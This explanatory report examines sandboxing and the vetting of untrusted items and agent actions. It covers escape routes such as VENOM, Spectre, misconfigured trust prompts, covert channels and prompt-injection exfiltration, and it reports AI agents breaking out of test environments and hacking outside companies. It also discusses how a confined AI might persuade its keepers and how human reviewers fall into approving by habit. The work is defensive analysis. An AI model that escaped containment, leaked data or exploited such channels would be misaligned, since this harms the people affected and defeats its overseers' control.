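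Calling the supplier works only if the employee uses the old phone number, since the thief may answer any number given in the email. If a small test payment arrives, it shows only that the account exists. To confirm that the supplier owns the account, the employee has to call the old number and ask how much the supplier received.

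## How can harm get out of the sandbox?

A trial run is safe only while the sandbox contains the item being tested. The item can break out, or leave traces that remain after the judge discards the item's work. It can also do harm through the judge, if the judge accepts a dangerous result or believes a misleading report.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

Most sandboxes share software or hardware with the host, and a flaw in anything they share may let the item escape. Engineers use the term "attack surface" for the parts that an attacker can reach.

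A container has a large attack surface because it uses the host's kernel. If the kernel mishandles a system call, a program in the container may be able to take over the host. A virtual machine has a separate kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel is still inside the sandbox. To get out, it must exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine or in the simulated devices. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtualisation for AI coding agents to keep the sandbox's kernel separate from the host's.

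| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What would let an item out |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, processor and memory | A flaw in the kernel, or a rule that allows the container too much |
| Virtual machine | Virtualisation software, simulated devices, processor and memory | A flaw in any of these |
| Physically separate computer | Nothing, except what people connect to it or carry between the two | A network cable, a disk or a person |

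A sheep dip was a separate computer, and its operators still had to carry disks to and from it.

### A flaw in a simulated floppy drive

VENOM, a flaw that became public in May 2015, was in the virtual machine's floppy disk controller, which hardly anyone was using. The controller was part of QEMU, a program that simulates a computer's hardware. The controller kept incoming commands in a fixed amount of memory and counted how much was in use. Matousek (2015), in *VENOM, don't get bitten*, explains that the count normally went back to zero after each command, but that after certain commands it did so late or not at all. Further data could then run past the end of the reserved memory. This buffer overflow could let a program in the virtual machine run its own code on the host, inside QEMU.

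Leaving the floppy drive out of a virtual machine's settings didn't protect users, because QEMU provided the controller anyway. In the worst case an attacker could have gained full control of the host, although Matousek had not seen anyone do this when he wrote. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) describes a second barrier that an attacker who escaped the virtual machine would have faced on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Ubuntu's usual management software ran QEMU under a restricted user account, with a security profile that limited what QEMU could do to the host.

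Unneeded features still make virtual machines easier to escape from. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits on GPT 5.6-Cyber, an AI model with hacking skills. The model succeeded often enough to convince the company that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. Even giving the virtual machine a display added flaws to exploit.

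### Wrong settings and permitted services

An item may not need a software flaw to get out of the sandbox if someone has set up the boundary badly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Code, a coding agent that asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three vulnerabilities in which the folder's contents took effect before the user answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a settings file in the folder as it started up, and the file could make it run a command. Anthropic then changed Claude Code to leave such files unread until the user agreed.

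The same mistake is easy to make in a trial run. If the mail system unpacks or previews an attachment before moving it to the sandbox, the attachment could already have attacked the software that opened it.

A boundary can also fail when everything works as designed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to approved internet addresses. One of these is Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to that service using the attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's account. The software that checked connections allowed the upload because the address was approved.

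Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the key issued for that session. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. A sandbox operator therefore has to check what a stranger can do through each permitted service, including which other computers the service can reach.

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and test systems found previously unknown flaws in the only network service they were allowed to use, and later broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also hacked outside companies during tests, which Anthropic blamed on human error involving a partner. Ordinary malware can try only the methods its author gave it, whereas a capable agent can look for a new way out when one fails.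 A sandbox's good record against malware is therefore weak evidence that it will contain an agent.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A program that can't cross the boundary may still be able to send signals across it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The program might do its job badly, which would leave wrong answers as evidence, or it might pass the data to its owner, which usually leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

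He divided the possible leaks into three kinds. One is the storage channel, a place where the program can leave information for its owner to read, such as a temporary file. A less obvious storage channel exists if the system prevents two programs from using a file at once. The confined program can open a file to signal 1 or leave it closed to signal 0, and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file.

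Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the program's owner has to see. If the price can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, the program can send the owner ten bits of the customer's data by choosing the price.

Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information. For example, the program can switch between heavy calculation and idleness, and another program on the same computer can detect its own work changing speed. Other activity will disturb the signal, but the sender can encode the message with enough repetition to get it through. Lampson pointed out that any effect above zero is enough, although the channel may be very slow.

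AI agents can also communicate through storage channels. Willison (2026) quotes a passage by Green about agents in separate sandboxes that left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages.

Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. This would be secure but impractical, because the program couldn't call the operating system to open a file. His alternative, masking, lets the customer decide in advance what outsiders will see. The customer sets the bill, much as a company states the price on a purchase order, and the seller can refuse the job. The customer also sets the program's visible effect on the computer, which the operating system enforces by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity.

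Masking can add a lot of overhead, so Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a limit on how much the program can leak. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, so it couldn't notice delays caused by others, but its users could still notice them with their own clocks.

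The operator of a trial run has an easier problem than Lampson's customer, because a leak requires both a secret and somebody to receive it. If the sandbox contains only invented data, there is little worth leaking, and if the computer runs nothing else, no other program can watch its load. Lampson also required that a confined program remember nothing from one use to the next. For a trial run, this means testing each item in a fresh sandbox, so that it can't leave anything behind for the next one.

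### What a processor doesn't undo

Alcatraz discards a program's work by deleting a private copy of the files. A processor also discards calculations many times a second, and in 2018 researchers showed that those discarded calculations could reveal secrets.

Programs often reach a decision that depends on a value the processor is still fetching from memory. Waiting for the value could take several hundred clock cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work. Instead, the processor saves its current state, guesses the decision and continues, which is called speculative execution. It keeps the results if the guess was right, and otherwise discards them and returns to the saved state.

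The processor doesn't restore its cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, after a wrong guess. Suppose a program checks whether a request may read a secret number, and it may not. The processor guesses that it may, reads the number, and uses it to choose which of several places in memory to read next. When the check fails, the processor discards the number, but the data from the place it read stays in the cache, so reading that place again is faster than reading the others. Another program can time its own reads to work out which place it was, and from that the secret number.

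In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Genkin and colleagues showed that an attacker can steer the processor's guesses so that it reads a chosen secret. In one test, their program read the entire memory of another program. In a second test, code written in JavaScript, the language of web pages, read data from the browser running it, which the browser's sandbox should have prevented. They confirmed the flaw in Intel and AMD processors and in phone processors based on ARM designs.

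*SoK* (2021), a survey of defences against Spectre, explains that the processor erases the effects a programmer can normally see but leaves changes in its internal parts. Any system meant to undo a trial has the same difficulty, because its designer needs a complete list of what the trial can change. Lampson had already doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel, even in a moderately complex system.

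New attacks of this kind are still appearing. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, which lets a program in a virtual machine read QEMU's memory on the host. On one type of AMD processor, it reads 32 bytes per second (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025). At that rate, copying a gigabyte would take almost a year, but copying a 32-byte encryption key would take one second once the attacker had found it.

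Linux's developers fixed VMScape by making Linux clear the processor's record of past guesses after the virtual machine runs and before QEMU resumes. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* notes that the slowdown is greatest for tasks that switch often between the virtual machine and QEMU. An operator can avoid the problem by running the item on a separate computer, because then no processor is shared.

### When the accepted result does the harm

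A user who keeps the photo album and deletes the program that made it has less to trust, but the album can still be dangerous. If its pages are web pages, they can contain a script that runs when the user opens them in a browser. The list of changes would look normal, because it would show a new album page, which the user asked for.

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found that several AI coding agents could get around their sandboxes by writing to a file they were allowed to change, such as a project's settings, which a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on.

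The danger of such a file, like that of a PostScript document, depends on which program reads it. A judge who checks only whether the item stayed in its own folder will miss this, because some files in that folder may control programs elsewhere. NVIDIA therefore advises blocking agents from changing configuration files, wherever those files are. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* goes further and draws the security boundary around every system that can receive, trust or act on what the agent produces.

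Before committing a result, the judge can check where it will go. The judge could have a photograph rebuilt from permitted parts, ask someone who understands a settings file to read it, and give any new program its own trial. This takes more work than accepting the whole folder, but only a few of the files may need close attention.

### When the report misleads the judge

The trial report that the judge reads often contains text the attacker wrote, such as file names, error messages or whatever the program displayed. If the judge is a language model, that text could contain an injected instruction. A human judge might believe a false explanation of why the program needed the user's passwords.

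Even people investigating an attack can spread it. At Anthropic, a researcher wrote a prompt that made Claude send passwords to an outside address. When staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Could anyone safely read a message from aliens?

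Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, examined an extreme case. Some earlier writing on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence had suggested that scientists study any message on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned argue that this can't make a complex message safe with certainty:

1. Scientists can print a simple picture and study it on paper. It can then do harm only through its meaning.
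2. A longer message may need a computer. If the senders compressed it, unpacking it could take billions of steps, and the unpacking instructions would be the senders' own code.
3. The message might contain an artificial intelligence that offers to answer questions. Suppose scientists run it on a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it.
4. To get any benefit, they have to talk to it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or promise to save a guard's dying daughter.
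5. If there is some chance in every period that people will release it, it will eventually get out.

The last step doesn't follow without a further assumption. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of release in year *i*, given that it hasn't happened yet, the chance that the AI is still confined after *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the chance of release is 1% every year, the chance that the AI stays contained falls to about 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years. But if the chance of release starts at 1% and halves each year, the total chance stays below 2%, however long the AI runs. The keepers can also remove the later risks by destroying the computer after a year. Eventual release is certain only if the AI keeps running and the risk doesn't shrink too fast.

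Hippke and Learned give reasons why the risk might persist. News of the AI could leak, and people might start a movement to free it, which a democratic government might find hard to resist. These scenarios are plausible, but Hippke and Learned don't estimate how likely any of them is. They rely on earlier work about confined AI for the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system could persuade or trick its keepers.

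Whether the keepers need to talk to what they are testing depends on what they want from it. A judge can learn a lot about an email attachment just by watching what it does. The keepers of the alien AI want answers from it, so watching in silence would be safer but almost useless. Most items in a sandbox also can't hold a conversation or adapt their arguments to a particular guard.

Certainty is also a very high standard, and quarantine may remove most of the risk even if no procedure can remove all of it. Hippke and Learned consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes their warnings about quarantine, but anyone who applies those warnings to AI in general also has to defend the assumptions about conversation and unlimited time.

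Their simplest example is a short message saying that the senders will blow up the Sun tomorrow. It could cause panic whether or not it was true, and a sandbox can't help with that.

### Reports with a fixed format

One way to protect the judge is to limit what the report can contain. Lampson noted that restricting the form of the bill could reduce a leak to between a few bits and tens of bits. A fixed-format report is limited in the same way as a quarantined model that must choose from a few categories. A form with ten yes-or-no questions carries at most ten bits, too few to convey a sad story or an injected instruction.

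The limit applies to each report, so the total grows with repeated trials. A thousand reports of ten bits each could carry 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of ordinary text. To send a message this way, the item would have to control the answers, and somebody outside would have to collect and decode them. The judge can prevent this by limiting the number of trials.

A fixed form also leaves out anything that its designer didn't think to include. Suppose the form records whether the photo album program deleted any pictures, contacted the internet or changed system folders. A new key in the user's login file would not appear, since that file is in the user's own folder. A space for comments would solve this but would let the attacker's text back in, so it is safer to add a count of all changes that the form doesn't cover. If the count isn't zero, an expert can open the full record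 with tools that the item can't alter.

Even a one-bit report, safe or unsafe, can be false and lead the agent to accept a harmful item. Software outside the sandbox should therefore fill in the report from what it observed, as SkillDetonate does, instead of relying on output from the item or the agent that used it.

Anthropic warns of a similar problem when one agent reads untrusted text and passes structured facts to another. The second agent may trust the facts too much because they came from its own system.

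Yes-or-no answers would protect the keepers of an alien AI fairly well, but they would be a slow way to get a cure for cancer. The keepers could allow longer answers if they had a reliable way to check them. Their own software could check a formal mathematical proof, for instance. But they couldn't reliably check the tiny medical robots in one of Hippke and Learned's examples if nobody on Earth understood how the robots worked.

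### Is stronger isolation enough?

After the 2026 escapes, some specialists argued that the sandboxes had been badly built. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, claims that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome at OpenAI. The article describes a method for scoring sandboxes on seven layers, including how they separate the agent from the host, which files and networks the agent can reach, and whether it can see any passwords. A layer scores low if the agent can ignore it and higher if the kernel enforces it. These distinctions are useful, but nobody can rerun the incident to test the claim about OpenAI, and the chief executive has a commercial interest in the subject.

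An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 provides better evidence for layers of defence. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences were little help because the request came from its user and looked like ordinary work. Anthropic concluded that only limits on Claude's access to files and the network would have stopped the theft.

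A second layer adds more protection when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose each of two layers lets through one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through both. If half the attacks that defeat the first layer also defeat the second, one in 200 gets through. Two virtual machines running the same version of QEMU, one inside the other, would both have had the VENOM flaw, while Ubuntu's restricted account was a different kind of barrier.

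Anthropic found that the parts it had built itself were usually weaker than widely used isolation software. Although this is one company's experience, and QEMU was widely used too, it is a good reason to examine the new connecting parts closely, since fewer people have tried to break them.

James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that researchers should strengthen sandboxes, and his group has worked on new software and hardware to make escapes harder. Stronger sandboxes would help against flaws like VENOM and Spectre, but they would not have prevented the leak from Claude Cowork, where the attacker used a connection that the product needed. Adding more layers doesn't stop this kind of leak if every layer allows the same connection.

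Green's argument about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, is harder to answer with isolation. In the passage that Willison quotes, Green asks readers to imagine email, Slack and shared documents in place of the shared package store. One personal agent could then receive hostile instructions and pass them to the next, even if each ran in its own sandbox. Blocking all messages would stop the worm, but it would also keep the agents from doing their work.

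Isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork. Administrators can collect records of that activity only afterwards, so these records don't replace live monitoring.

Strong isolation makes sense for a trial run. The operator can use a disposable computer with invented data and no network, stop the trial after a fixed time, and let out only a short report. An assistant doing actual work needs real data and connections, so its owner also has to control what it does with them. SC Media recommends checking each action against permissions that the agent can't change, and requiring separate authorisation for payments and transfers of sensitive data.

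## What does vetting cost, and when is it worth the price?

A company that tests every incoming item pays for every trial, although most items are harmless. Whether the testing is worth it depends on how many hostile items arrive and how much harm the trials prevent.

### Five kinds of cost

Extra computing is the easiest burden to measure. The user-level version of Alcatraz makes programs take roughly twice as long, and an assistant that has a copy of itself read every email first doubles its reading. The harm from delay varies more. A day's wait hardly matters for a newsletter but can be dangerous for an urgent security fix, so most package tools exempt such fixes from their waiting periods.

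Third, the trial can reject good items, and its restrictions can prevent the agent from completing its work. CaMeL's policies almost halved the number of banking tasks it completed. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites a detector of injected instructions whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's score on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Staff also have to review what the trial flags. If a company receives 1,000 attachments a day and the trial flags 5% of them, staff have 50 to examine, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each.

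Finally, the sandbox needs upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Detection also gets worse if nobody maintains it. In *When Hackers Talk*, a mathematical study of detection, a system gradually loses its ability to tell hackers from honest users as conditions change, and a sudden shock can greatly reduce that ability. Upkeep costs about the same however many items the company tests. At $50,000 a year, it adds $5 per trial if the company runs 10,000 trials and five cents if it runs a million.

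### What memory defences cost when nobody attacks

Bhowmik tested four defences against memory poisoning on conversations that contained no attacks, to measure the defences' side effects. Most studies instead measure how many attacks a defence stops. He used five long conversations from a public test set, cut each to its first 150 messages, and had an AI assistant save memories from them and answer 255 questions. He ran the assistant three times with no defence, with each defence separately and with all four together, using the same language model throughout.

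| Defence | What it blocks | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Messages with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | 0% | None of 2,250 messages |
| Provenance check | Messages that didn't come from the user | 0% | None of 2,250 messages |
| Anomaly detector | Messages that a language model finds suspicious | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%) |
| Reranker | Recalled memories that a language model distrusts | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 recalled memories (2.2%) |
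| All four | Any of these | 4.5% | 9 messages and 1.3% of recalled memories |

None of the defences measurably reduced the number of correct answers. Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points with the reranker (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8), so a loss of a point or two is still possible. It rose by 4.7 points with the anomaly detector, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking one message changes which memories the assistant saves afterwards, and accuracy on a single conversation moved by up to 9 points even with a defence that blocked nothing.

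The accuracy figures also don't show how much the reranker withheld. It removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a review of 50 removals found only two that the content justified. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question, but in only three of those cases was the assistant's answer wrong with the defence and right without it. The consequences might be worse for an assistant that handles payments if the missing memory were a note to phone suppliers before changing their account numbers.

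An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. About two-thirds of that drop came from a mistake in the comparison, because the assistants with and without the reranker used different language models.

The defences had only small drawbacks in these tests, which is encouraging, but the results come from one small model and five conversations. The provenance check could not block anything, because the test data didn't record where messages came from. In an assistant that reads outside email, the same check would block every message from a supplier. The study also can't show whether the defences are worth having, because that depends on the attacks they would stop.

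### A model of the choice

The costs and benefits fit into a simple model. Suppose an incoming item is hostile with probability *p*. If the company accepts it, a hostile item does harm *L* and a good one brings benefit *B*. A trial costs *c*, catches a share *d* of hostile items and wrongly rejects a share *f* of good ones. A hostile item escapes the sandbox during its trial with probability *e* and then does harm *E*.

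The average value of each choice is

accept at once: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

try it first: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *peE* − *c*

reject: 0

Trying the item first is better than accepting it at once when

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *peE* + *c*

The left side is the harm that the trial prevents. The right side is the sum of the good items lost, the harm from escapes and the resources the trial uses.

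In an invented example, a good item is worth $10 and a hostile one does $10,000 of harm. A trial costs $2, catches 80% of hostile items and rejects 5% of good ones. One hostile item in 100 escapes the sandbox during the trial and does $20,000 of harm.

| Share of items that are hostile | Accept at once | Try first | Reject | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $9.00 | $7.28 | $0 | Accept |
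| 1 in 1,000 | −$0.01 | $5.29 | $0 | Try first |
| 1 in 100 | −$90.10 | −$14.60 | $0 | Reject |

The trial is the best choice only when between about 1 in 3,100 and 1 in 295 items are hostile. Below that range, hostile items are too rare to justify spending $2 on each trial, and above it, the trial lets too many through. For example, if 100 of 10,000 items are hostile, the trial lets through 20, which do $200,000 of harm, while the good items that pass are worth only about $94,000.

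Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test that is itself risky. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) advises testing only when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds, and gives formulas for both. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a doctor without a test has a single threshold, which an imperfect test splits in two. In the company's case, the single threshold is about 1 in 1,000, where accepting everything is worth the same as rejecting everything.

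The range depends on how good and how cheap the trial is:

| Change to the example | The trial is best when the hostile share is between |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,100 and 1 in 295 |
| It catches 50% of hostile items | 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 695 |
| It catches 95% of hostile items | 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 95 |
| It costs 50 cents | 1 in 7,800 and 1 in 245 |
| It costs $5 | 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 490 |

Better detection mainly makes the trial useful for riskier items, while a lower price mainly makes it useful for safer ones. If the trial caught less than about 27% of hostile items, or cost more than about $7.30, it would never be the best choice.

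The company rarely knows *p*. Liu and colleagues confirmed that at least 0.16% of the skills they collected were malicious (about 1 in 630), while Zhao and colleagues confirmed 0.95% in a different collection (about 1 in 105). With the values in the example, the company should try a skill first if the lower figure is right and reject it if the higher one is.

For the email with the thief's bank account number and no hidden text, *d* is no higher than *f*, so the company would do better to spend its money on the phone call. Suppose the invoice is for $20,000, one such email in five is false, and a call to the supplier exposes 99% of the false ones. Each call then takes a few minutes and prevents an average loss of $3,960.

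### When attackers respond

The model treats *p* and *d* as fixed, but attackers can change both. If they learn to pass the trial so often that it catches only 20% of hostile items, the trial's average value at a hostile share of 1 in 1,000 falls from $5.29 to −$0.71. The company would then be better off accepting everything or rejecting everything.

A trial can also deter attackers. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, modelled this as a game between hackers and a company that can inspect its users' activity by hand. The company can also buy a detector to help it choose whom to inspect.

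Suppose a break-in is worth 6 to a hacker, the penalty for getting caught is 10, and an inspection always finds the break-in. The hacker gains from breaking in only if the chance of getting caught is below 60%. If a detector flags 80% of break-ins, the company can deter hackers by inspecting only the users who set off an alarm. If it flags 50%, inspecting all of those users isn't enough. The company also has less reason to inspect users who don't set off an alarm, so in this model hackers attack more often than they would without a detector, and the company loses more.

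The detector is therefore worth having only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, 60% in this example. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005), by the same researchers, attributes the detector's positive value to deterrence rather than to better detection. The paper also finds that a company is never worse off with a detector if it adjusts the settings optimally for the hackers it faces.

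Deterrence requires a penalty, and the anonymous author of a malicious skill may lose only an account and some work. A sandbox therefore probably deters them much less than the detector deters hackers in the model.

### When a second trial repeats the first mistake

If a second trial made mistakes independently of the first, the two together would catch 96% of hostile items instead of 80%. At a hostile share of 1 in 400, the second trial would then prevent about $4 of harm per item and cost about $2.50, including the loss from rejecting more good items.

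If the second trial makes the same mistakes as the first, it prevents nothing and still costs about $2. This is likely when the trials are alike, since a program set to activate next month will pass both. False alarms also repeat. Bhowmik's anomaly detector blocked the same three messages in every repetition, and the reranker removed each memory it flagged 2.4 times on average. A second trial is worth its price mainly when its conditions differ from the first trial's.

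### Reviewers who approve by habit

Companies often ask a person to make the final decision, but people get worse at it when they have to approve many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

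An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making the classifier the default, so it has an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, with a detection rate of 13.6% and the example's other values, asking for approval would never be worth $2 an item.

The same problem appears in real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run any code its author put in the script.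 A list of changed files, like the one in Alcatraz, would let the user judge the command's effects.

Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which actions an agent should ask about. The agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

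A long record of approvals can mislead software that learns from it. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A tool that treated these clicks as growing trust might ask for approval even less often, although the programmers had just been busy.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) recommends treating a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A reviewer can read five requests carefully but, given 300, may approve the dangerous one without noticing. The paper's results come from a mathematical model, not from experiments with people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits them. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans and 3% of its requests for permission. This suggests that people don't approve everything automatically, although plans may simply contain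 more to disagree with.

Companies can also make the reviewer's job easier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, training them to recognise likely errors, and choosing people who don't benefit from an approval. But the most direct remedy is to send reviewers fewer items.

### Sorting by source and stakes

A company can save money by testing only the items that are likely to be worth a trial. It can estimate *p* from an item's source and *L* from what the item could affect. Microsoft lets administrators turn detonation off for selected recipients, but advises this only for people whose mail all comes from trusted senders.

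Claude Code's auto mode decides which of an agent's actions to check based on the stakes. It lets the agent take actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because version control records every change and the user can review the edits later. A classifier checks the rest, including commands and connections to the internet. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for changes to high-stakes systems.

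Sorting by source alone is risky because an attacker may steal a trusted account, as in the attack on chalk. The company can therefore test a random sample of the items it would normally accept without testing. This makes that route less attractive to attackers and helps estimate *p*.

### Using a cheap check first

Static inspection is usually much cheaper than a trial, so the company can scan every item and run trials only on those the scan flags. Suppose the scan costs ten cents and flags 90% of hostile items and 10% of good ones. The average cost per item falls from $2 to about 30 cents, and vetting becomes worthwhile when about 1 in 20,000 items is hostile, instead of 1 in 3,100.

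The disadvantage is that the company never tries the hostile items that the scan misses. The two checks together catch 72% of hostile items, compared with 80% when the company tries everything, so skipping the scan is better when more than about 1 in 360 items is hostile. A scan may also miss far more than 10% of hostile items. In Pandey and colleagues' study, static analysis had missed 33 of the 44 skills that the sandbox flagged.

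Anthropic's classifier works in two stages too. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage, which examined only flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

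### Accepting now and undoing later

If the company can undo most of the harm, it can accept more items without a trial. In the example, suppose it can reverse 90% of the harm from an accepted item, which reduces *L* from $10,000 to $1,000. It should then accept items immediately if fewer than about 1 in 240 are hostile. But it has to notice the harm before it can reverse it, and if it notices only half the hostile items in time, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,700.

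Microsoft's email service continues to check delivered messages against new information about malware and quarantines harmful ones, even if the recipient has already read them. It searches only the last 48 hours of delivered mail, so a message found to be harmful after three days stays in the mailbox. Removing a message also can't recover a payment the recipient has already sent.

Undoing a memory is harder than deleting one entry. Bhowmik found that blocking one message changed what the assistant saved later, so deleting a bad entry after a month may leave other entries that depend on it. The assistant would need a record of which entries and actions used the bad one, or a copy of its whole memory saved before it accepted the message.

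### Sharing verdicts

Many companies receive the same packages and skills, so they can share the results of a trial. If 100 companies split the cost of a $2 trial, each pays two cents, and the trial is worthwhile if at least about 1 in 15,000 packages or skills is hostile.

Mozilla's tool cargo vet does this for human reviews of packages in the programming language Rust. It checks whether the project's own developers, or an organisation they trust, have reviewed each package the project uses. Reviewers can save time by examining only the differences between a new version and one already approved. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) announced that the company would publish its reviews so that other projects could import them.

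A shared verdict also spreads any mistake to everyone who relies on it. Because the companies run one trial instead of 100, an attacker has to get past only one sandbox or reviewer. ChromiumOS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system, can't automatically accept outside reviews of the Rust packages it imports. According to the project's documentation, Google's security rules require its own staff to review them.
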